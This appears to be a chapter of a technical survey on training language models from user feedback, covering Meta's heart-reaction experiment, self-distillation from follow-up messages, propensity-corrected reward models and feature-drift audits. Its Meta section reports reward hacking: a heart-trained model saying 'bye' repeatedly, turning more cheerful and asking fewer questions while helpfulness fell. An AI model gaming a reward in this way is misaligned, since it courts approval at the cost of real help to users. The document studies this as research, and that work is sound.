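The most complete public account of training on a single user signal is Meta's "Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback". Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and easy to read as positive or negative. They admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes", and they check the choice later by looking at how the trained model behaves. They chose heart reactions, which are rare, but Meta had enough traffic to supply 100,000 hearted messages for training.

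To test the link with long-term satisfaction, the team checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of staying vary with each signal, and controlled for factors such as the number of prompts a user wrote on the first day. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to about 31.6%.

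The classifier that predicts hearts reads up to ten turns of conversation and the latest answer. Given one hearted message and one without a heart, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), so it did little to reward longer answers. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

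The classifier also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely heart a refusal. Removing such examples from the training data with a safety filter barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. *WildReward* (2026), which studies follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations, also found users responding negatively when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request.

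Before training a policy on the classifier, the team checked it against past launches. They took ten versions of Meta's chat model, computed each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the scores with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. This made the classifier useful for screening new versions before release. But the team had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well across models not trained on it can stop doing so once a policy is trained to raise it.

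The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
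| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in live use, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with an interval from about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many come from the same person.

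Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as falling by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. But the helpfulness model uses Bradley-Terry scores, in which only differences have meaning, so these percentages don't measure the size of the loss. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The average losses are real but smaller than the percentages suggest, though losses on particular kinds of question could be larger.

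The classifier's predictions stayed reasonably accurate during training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the increases in hearts from live users. The weaker assumption was that a heart indicates a good answer.

The model's repeated goodbyes are an example of this. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, but a farewell is a spurious feature because it is not what made the conversation good. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them well and said "bye", and did so again after each further message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

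Yet farewells explain little of the gain. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2% more of its messages, and if each of those was twice as likely to earn a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have had another cause, most likely the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed when they read the answers. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A developer can count goodbyes and penalise them, but deciding how much cheerfulness is too much is much harder.

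Han and colleagues limited the hacking by trying several weights and rejecting the highest. For future work, they also suggest a stricter rule that rewards the model for predicted hearts only if the answer scores well on helpfulness. The model would then still be rewarded for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in the middle of one.

### What retention shows

According to Meta's retention figures, people who heart more messages are somewhat more likely to stay. This does not show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because cheerful users, or users who came for companionship, may give more hearts and return more often whatever the model writes.

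Even if hearts caused retention at the estimated rate, the aggressive version would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The odds ratio of 1.08 is for an increase of ten percentage points in a user's heart rate, which is a hundred times the average rate. The aggressive version raised the average from 0.1% to 0.128%. The published results of the live test include hearts but not retention.

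The Google study found a similarly weak link. Developers whose messages were more positive in one four-week period were more likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounts for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Some people return to a tool because their employer provides it, because they have formed a habit, or because they are lonely. Others leave because the tool solved their problem. Retention is more informative in a randomised test. If users of a new version return less often than users of the old one, the new version is the likely cause, and the developer has good reason to find out why. A rise is harder to interpret because it may reflect usefulness or dependence.

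Retention is also hard to use as a training signal because it arrives late and cannot easily be credited to one answer among hundreds. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict than hearts.

### Learning from follow-up messages

In a follow-up message, a user can explain what was wrong with a response, while a heart shows only that they reacted warmly. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) looks for unambiguous feedback in these messages, such as "thank you!", "that's wrong", or a rephrased question.

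*WildReward* classed 82% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from public conversations as neutral and 17% as negative, leaving about 1% positive. Users rarely comment on what already works, so a developer who trains only on follow-ups will learn much more about what to change than about what to keep.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's message itself for training, whereas the usual approach converts each message into a score and trains on that. A model can often improve an answer once it has read the user's complaint. The paper's method, self-distillation, trains the model to answer from the start as it would after reading the complaint.

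One of their examples is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. The method shows the model the question again with the objection added. It then computes how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer. For the token y_i in an answer to prompt x, followed by the user's message o, the training signal is the log-ratio

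$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where y_{<i} is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the probability of "YES" was 0.8 without the objection and is 0.9 with it. The log-ratio is 0.12, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. If the probability of the comma falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its log-ratio is −2.3, and training makes it much less likely. The model learns to stop after one word. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

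When the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange. This happens, for example, when someone gets help with an email and then asks for 27 × 4. The method depends on this property because most follow-ups carry no feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected for containing feedback. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general chat, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it did slightly better on tests of instruction-following, coding and knowledge. With an unfiltered sample of the same size, the win rate rose only to 50.7%, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9% to 46.1%) but also did worse on hard prompts. Older GPT models had written the answers in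 these conversations, so the experiments did not test how a model changes when it learns from reactions to its own answers over many rounds.

A separate test did use the model's own answers, with simulated users. One user preferred concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

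Such fast learning is valuable in a personal assistant but risky in a model that many people share. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Even learning from harmless requests is a problem if the model then applies one person's preferences to everyone.

### Separating corrections from personal requests

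Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This is useful to know about that user, but it does not mean every pasta recipe should be vegan. When they used a model to sort real complaints and corrections, it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

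Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built this distinction into training. Their system first splits each message into separate points, because people often mix a correction with a preference and a new request. It then sorts the points by asking whether an answer could ignore them and still fully meet the original request:

- **Fix:** every good answer must satisfy the point, such as a factual correction.
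- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the request but optional, such as asking for an analogy from the kitchen.
- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in users' messages as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Only Fix points are treated as reasons to change the model's default behaviour, which they train through self-distillation. Spec points train a separate add-on that takes a finished draft and either leaves it unchanged or suggests a refinement. Null points are not used for training.

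On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole messages raised it to 49.6. To check that separating Fix and Spec points helped, Li and colleagues also trained a version of Ministral3-14B that learned both together as default behaviour. It scored 51.1, compared with 53.2 for the full system. The add-on also needed examples of drafts that required no change, to learn when to do nothing. In one test, leaving these out lowered accuracy at following instructions from 69.7% to 57.6%.

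The gains were smaller with real feedback. Training on real conversations raised Ministral3-14B's win rate against the original logged answers by only about one percentage point. Lower-quality feedback may be part of the reason. A model rated the training feedback as relevant, specific and usable in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones. Methods that do well with simulated users are therefore likely to do less well with developers' own users.

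### What model judges miss

Developers often use a language model to decide which feedback to trust, or to check whether training on it helped. Two studies suggest that these models miss much of what users notice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues first tested whether feedback helps a model repair an answer. They took 500 difficult prompts, mostly on coding and maths, and had a model introduce one of four kinds of error into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Another model tried to improve each answer, with or without simulated feedback explaining the problem. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

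| Model that revises the answer | Feedback | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Simulated | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Simulated | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% |

They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better in the cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. With real complaints, it chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The judge tended to reward changes of style, while feedback had led to more changes of substance. This may explain why, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had found that answers revised with feedback lost to answers written from scratch when a reward model compared them.

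The figures for real complaints are less reliable than they look. The judge could declare a tie, which counted as a mistake, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. A complaint counted as "fixed" if the revision addressed it, even if the user was wrong. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check on real data. On the simulated errors, which avoid most of these problems, the judge still missed the fix in 45% of the Gemini 3 Flash cases.

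Hong and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked 26 models to predict whether real users had liked or disliked an answer. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the liked answers but only 62% of the disliked ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised almost every liked answer but 12% of the disliked ones. A model the team trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72% of the disliked answers.

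Verbosity was the most common fault in the disliked answers, so dislikes could help correct length bias. But a developer who uses a general-purpose model to filter out "unjustified" dislikes may discard the ones prompted by verbosity.

### When learning from reactions makes a model worse

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns from its work every night for weeks. In most of the experiments, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, a judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and the model trained on those. Kongsilp ran 127 such simulations, some lasting a year, and varied the judge.

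When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. In year-long runs, the average score fell to 5 when the model judged its own work and could also read the user's reaction.

A separate model that judged success only from users' reactions did better at first, but it scored some failures as successes because the users were polite. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers and the model being trained bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge recorded a perfect success. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed on the first night, after the model had trained on one to three such failures.

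Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 16% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model had only about two attempts a day to learn from, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp could not explain this decline, since few of the chosen attempts were failures.

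Interpreting reactions more accurately cannot help when users do not know what happened. In a customer-service simulation, an agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see. Customers often thanked it sincerely after it had made a mistake, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from true successes, the rate still fell, but only to 13%. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other tasks.

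All the users were simulated and the models were tiny. In the shop, the model learned little besides completing a purchase, so a few bad examples could undo that unusually easily. But hidden outcomes are a problem for models of any size. Users can usually judge whether an answer is clear, friendly or too long, but they often can't tell whether a medical claim is true or a refund has gone through. Where they can't tell, Kongsilp recommends combining their reactions with outcomes that the system can verify.

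## Correcting for silent and inattentive users

A user who likes an answer and moves on leaves the same record as one who gives up in annoyance. A developer who treats every silence as a bad review confuses how much users like an answer with its propensity, the chance that they react to it at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, separates the two by modelling an observed copy as a preference multiplied by an action:

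$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is ready to act. Y is 1, meaning the user copies the answer, only if Y* and T are both 1.

Suppose users like 70% of a chatbot's factual answers and 70% of its conversational ones. They copy half of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will learn scores of 0.35 for factual answers and 0.035 for conversational ones. Dividing each score by the propensity, which is the share of liked answers that users copy, restores 0.7 for both.

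The damage from uncorrected scores depends on what the propensity varies with. A policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so if the propensity depends only on the prompt, the scores still rank the answers correctly, but the differences between them shrink. The scores of a liked and a disliked conversational answer differ by 0.05 instead of 1, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty β twenty times as large for conversation. For factual answers the difference is 0.5, which has the same effect as doubling β. The model therefore improves much more slowly at conversation than at factual answers.

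The damage is worse when propensity varies between answers to the same prompt. Someone with a noisy neighbour might get either a letter to send or advice on what to say. If users like both equally but copy 50% of the letters they like and 5% of the advice they like, the letter scores 0.315 higher. With β at 0.1, that gap moves an even mix of the two towards 96% letters.

### Weighting the reactions that do arrive

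Statisticians call this kind of data "positive and unlabelled", because it contains some confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives. Medical records are similar, since a missing diagnosis may only mean that the patient never saw a doctor. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, adapted inverse propensity weighting to such data. If the propensity is t, each copied answer stands for 1/t liked answers, of which 1/t − 1 went uncopied. The corrected loss is

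$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\, Y_i\left(\frac{1}{t_i}\,\ell_1 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{t_i}\Big)\,\ell_0\right) + (1-Y_i)\,\ell_0 \right]$$

where ℓ₁ is the model's loss on an answer if the user liked it and ℓ₀ its loss if the user did not. In a sample of 1,000 conversational answers, users copy about 35. Each copy counts as 20 likes, which makes 700. The 965 uncopied answers count as dislikes, but each copy also cancels 19 of them, which leaves 300.

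Bekker and colleagues proved that this loss is correct on average if the propensities are right. It can still be noisy. With 35 copies, chance typically moves the estimated 70% by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for factual answers. For a signal as rare as Meta's hearts, the weights would be in the hundreds. Errors in the propensities also bias the estimate, and underestimates do more harm than overestimates. If the true propensity is 5%, assuming 6% gives an estimate of 58%, while assuming 4% gives 88%.

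Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts how users would rate every answer. It corrects these predictions using the model's errors on the answers that users did rate, weighting each error by inverse propensity. If the model predicts that users like 60% of answers but raters like 70%, the correction adds ten percentage points. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

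But the method requires data on which users acted, including the unhappy ones. Thumbs ratings provide this because users can press either thumbs up or thumbs down. Copy data doesn't identify unhappy users, because someone who would have copied a better answer looks the same as someone who never copies anything.

Other researchers treat the whole task as causal inference. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) did so for datasets that pair each text with a number measuring its readers' response. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, contrast "observational" feedback from users with the "experimental" feedback that annotators give under controlled conditions. Developers choose which answers are judged in an experiment, but users of a live product choose which answers to react to, so the data also reflect their reasons for reacting.

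### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM, the method that *Unbiased Reward Modeling* proposes, tries to learn preferences and propensities together from copies alone. It assigns each answer to four hidden groups, according to whether the user liked it and whether the user was ready to act. A copied answer must be positive and active. For an uncopied one, the method computes the probability of each remaining group from its current estimates of p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and t, the propensity:

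$$P(\text{negative, active}) = \frac{(1-p)\,t}{1-pt}, \qquad P(\text{positive, passive}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}, \qquad P(\text{negative, passive}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

The denominator is the overall chance of seeing no copy. With the true values from the earlier example, the probabilities are:

| Group | Liked | Ready to act | Uncopied factual answer | Uncopied conversational answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
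| Positive, active | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, active | No | Yes | 23.1% | 1.6% |
| Positive, passive | Yes | No | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| Negative, passive | No | No | 23.1% | 29.5% |

Silence lowers the estimated chance that a user liked a factual answer from 70% to 54%. It barely changes the estimate for a conversational answer, because users rarely copy those even when they like them.

These probabilities then serve as soft labels for two small neural networks, which sit on top of a frozen language model. Let w be the probability that the user liked the answer (the two positive groups added together) and v the probability that the user was ready to act (the two active groups). The losses are

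$$L_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad L_{\mathrm{prop}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[v_i \log t_i + (1-v_i)\log(1-t_i)\big]$$

For each batch of answers, the method computes p and t, works out the group probabilities, and updates both networks while holding those probabilities fixed. The next batch uses the new estimates. After training, the developer keeps the preference network as the reward model and discards the other network.

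The paper's main theorem states that if the group probabilities are correct, the preference loss equals, on average, the loss computed from users' true preferences. For example, the 35% of factual answers that users copied have a label of 1 and the other 65% have a label of 0.538, so the average label is 0.7.

### What the experiments tested

The researchers had no data on real copying, so they simulated it. They used three datasets with known labels (helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF) and split each label at its median into liked and disliked. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

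| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM without hidden likes | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM with frozen propensities | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

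The weighting and doubly robust methods did poorly partly because the researchers used versions designed for explicit ratings and counted answers that users didn't copy as dislikes. The researchers did not test Bekker and colleagues' version, which avoids this mistake.

The team also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two policies. With Qwen2.5-7B, 93% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, were safe using ImplicitRM, compared with 91% using the best competitor and 84% when silence counted as dislike.

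However, the simulation left out the problem that motivates the method, because it based the chance of acting on whether the user liked the answer, not on the type of question. It then hid some of the copies at random, so all liked answers had the same chance of a recorded copy. Treating silence as dislike then makes every score too low by the same factor but does not change the ranking. The low scores reduce R², so some of ImplicitRM's advantage may come from correcting the scale. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of liked answers, and only 0.10 when they copied 90%.

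### Why copies alone cannot settle the split

The theorem assumes that the group probabilities are right, but the method computes them from p and t, the two quantities it is meant to learn. The data determine only the product of p and t. For example, a conversational answer would have a copy rate of 3.5% if 70% of users liked it and 5% of those users copied it, or if 7% liked it and half of those copied it.

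Training does not correct a wrong split between p and t. Suppose the estimates start at p = 0.07 and t = 0.5. Each uncopied answer then gets a 3.6% chance of having been liked, and averaging over copied and uncopied answers gives 7% again. The same happens with any split that has the right product pt, because the average label is pt + p(1 − t) = p.

The two losses are also symmetric, in that swapping p and t exchanges them without changing the fit to the data. The equations therefore don't determine which network learns preference and which learns propensity. In ImplicitRM, the design and inputs don't determine this either, because they are the same for both networks.

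Bekker and colleagues had described a very similar alternating method and this problem in 2018. If any answer can have any propensity, they wrote, nobody can tell a low propensity from a low chance of approval. They also showed that a loss with the same form as ImplicitRM's preference loss falls to zero if the model predicts that users like everything, so a low loss doesn't show that the split is right. When liked and disliked answers are hard to tell apart, they recommend using the alternating method to estimate propensities, then retraining the preference model with the weighted loss.

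### Assumptions and data that would help

It can help to assume that propensity depends on fewer things than preference does. For example, a developer might assume that the chance of copying a liked answer depends only on the type of task. Differences in copy rates within a type then reflect differences in preference. The overall level of preference for each type is still unknown, because the copy rates would be the same if users liked those answers ten times as often but copied the ones they liked a tenth as often.

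To determine that level, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists several possible assumptions. The easiest to apply is that some examples, called an "anchor set", are certainly positive. If a developer can identify conversational answers that almost everyone likes, and users copy 5% of them, then the propensity for conversational answers is 5%. The assumption that only task type affects the propensity would fail in the noisy neighbour example, because users are more likely to copy a letter than advice.

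Measuring p and t with new data is safer than assuming their values. The developer can pick answers at random and ask the users who received them whether they were satisfied. If 2,000 people reply about conversational answers, 1,400 are satisfied and 70 of those copied the text, then p, the share who were satisfied, is 70%, and t, the share of satisfied users who copied, is 5%. Random selection stops the developer from asking only certain kinds of user, but some of them may not reply. If satisfied users reply more readily, the survey also has a propensity problem and overestimates p, though the problem is smaller if most people answer.

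Randomly encouraging people to copy would not be enough to estimate their propensity to copy. If a more prominent copy button doubles the number of copies, the developer learns that the propensity doubled, but not whether it went from 5% to 10% or from 25% to 50%.

Developers can also have annotators label a random sample of answers, if the annotators' standards are close enough to the users'. Labels from a language model are cheaper, but they are least reliable for errors that the model can't fix without a user's feedback, which is where the developer most needs them. In a test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions of which only one had fixed an error. It chose the right one 88% of the time when it could also fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it could fix the error only with a user's feedback.

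Online training requires fresh samples, whichever source a developer uses, because a new policy writes answers in new forms. For example, a propensity measured when the model answered in prose may be wrong once it answers in bullet points.

### When unhappy users react more

Dissatisfied users may be more likely than satisfied ones to rate an answer. Suppose 5% of all answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. If everyone is equally likely to react, users like only a third of the answers. But if 7% of satisfied users and 33% of dissatisfied users react, they like about 70%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as two equations with three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two reaction rates.

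They simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 10,000 answers from UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. By that standard, 62% of the answers were good, but the raw share of thumbs-up was 26%. Inverse propensity weighting by topic raised the estimate only to 38%, because unhappy users were overrepresented within each topic as well. They then added rough prior beliefs that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. This gave an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

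The interval is wide, but in 50 repeats with different simulated habits it always contained the true value. A simpler model, with the same reaction rate for satisfied and dissatisfied users, gave much narrower intervals, none of which contained it. Both models fitted the observed thumbs up and down about equally well, so a good fit to the feedback is not evidence that the correction worked. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged.

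The test favoured the priors, because the assumed 7% was also the average in the simulation. When the simulated users had no tendency to complain, the priors made the estimate worse. It was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the estimate from weighting by topic was almost exact.

### Flaws that users do not notice

All these corrections try to recover what silent users thought of an answer. They cannot recover what users would have thought if they had noticed a mistake. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, extends the Bradley-Terry model to cover this:

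$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = d + a\,\Delta$$

Δ is the true gap in value, the gap a person would see after considering everything relevant. The attention, a, scales that gap, and the default, d, is a pull towards one answer whatever its merits, such as a preference for a familiar format. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a is 1 and d is 0.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, including one in a database command. The correct command deletes inactive accounts. The faulty one leaves out the condition and deletes every account, but reads just as smoothly. Suppose the true gap between them is 2 points. With full attention, people choose the correct command 88% of the time. If they skim, with an attention of 0.1, they choose it 55% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of only 0.2. It would learn the same gap from two answers of nearly equal value.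 Xing calls the first case "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close".

If the faulty command also comes with a friendlier explanation, worth 0.5 points by default, people choose the correct command only 43% of the time. Training with β at 0.1 then reduces the correct command's share from 50% to about 5%.

Length, layout, fluency and confidence are easy to see, while checking accuracy or the safety of code takes effort. A reward model can therefore learn that users care more about tone than accuracy, even though they would say the opposite on reflection. Xing's model assigns one level of attention to each comparison, so applying it to separate features goes beyond the paper, but the same reasoning holds.

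Collecting more votes is an inefficient remedy. The number needed grows with 1/a², where a is the attention level, so a tenth of the attention requires roughly a hundred times as many votes. To tell which command is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least 2 votes at full attention and at least 82 at an attention of 0.1, even with no default. If a default outweighs the part of the gap that people notice, more votes only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. As with copies, the developer can't separate the unknowns using the votes alone, because many different sets of values, attention levels and defaults would produce exactly the same votes.

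Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is dense and people skim it. They prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives B a score of about 0.63, A about 0.52 and C zero. It ranks B above A because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

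Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. If every model had a single score, the gap between models A and C would equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Inconsistencies with this rule made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected by chance. They were largest for coding, which fits the theory, but absent for maths, where answers are also hard to check. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that inattention was the cause.

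Recording how long people take to choose might help separate hidden gaps from small ones. In one study, 25 people judging the angles of bars took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the gap. But a user who misses a mistake may also choose quickly, and nobody has tested this measure on chatbot answers.

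The more direct remedy is to help annotators notice the differences that matter. A developer can give them more time and access to sources, highlight where two answers disagree, or show the results of automated checks. For features that are hard to see, a few comparisons made this way can be more useful than thousands of quick reactions. In the database example, running both commands on test data would make the difference obvious.

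## Measuring which features the model gains and loses

A feature can become more common because users like it, because the reward model overrates it, or because training spreads it to contexts where nobody rewarded it. A developer has to measure the feature at several points in the loop to tell these causes apart. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

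After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI checked the word only because a safety researcher had noticed it in a few responses and asked to add it to a review of verbal tics. OpenAI found the cause months later, when a breakdown by setting showed that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. It then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. Reusing model outputs for training probably helped the habit spread, since GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions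 of goblins.

### Where a shift can begin

The same steps work for other features. The developer lists candidate features, then measures each one in the preference data, in the reward model's scores, and in the policy's answers after every round.

| Stage | What to measure | What an imbalance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | How often people choose the answer with the feature when the other answer lacks it | People prefer the feature, or something that goes along with it |
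| Reward model | How often the version of an answer with more of the feature scores higher | If people show no such preference, the reward model has added or exaggerated it |
| Policy | The feature's share of answers to a fixed set of prompts | If the reward model is neutral, the likely cause is the update itself or reused outputs |

Suppose the share of answers with caveats falls from 20% to 5%. If users chose the answer without a caveat in 65% of the pairs where only one answer had one, the shift began with users' preferences. If they chose it only half the time, but the reward model scores it higher in 80% of those pairs, the next step is to examine the reward model.

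The prompts need to stay fixed because users' questions change. For example, an unchanged model might write more caveats in the week before a tax deadline because more people are asking about taxes. It also helps to score a fresh sample of live prompts, in case the fixed set no longer resembles what people ask.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made the first of these counts on 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A developer can use only the pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't, and needs about 500 of them to distinguish 54.4% from chance.

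### Features named in advance and features found in the data

The simplest list consists of features that someone already suspects, some of which a rule can score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, and Meta tracks stylistic features of its character models in a similar way. Rules take little compute and always give the same result. No simple rule recognises flattery or vagueness, so developers usually ask a language model to label those. Either way, the list contains only features that somebody thought of, and OpenAI's list included goblins by luck.

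The alternative is to discover features from the data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. It first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret the numbers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four can be active for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emoji and the other not.

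In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. The third step ties the feature to preference with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell\big)$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j for the pair, and ℓ is the difference in word count between A and B. The coefficient b_j measures how strongly feature j is associated with being chosen, after controlling for length.

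The researchers applied this to seven datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of annotators' choices, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. On average, predictions of choices based on the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

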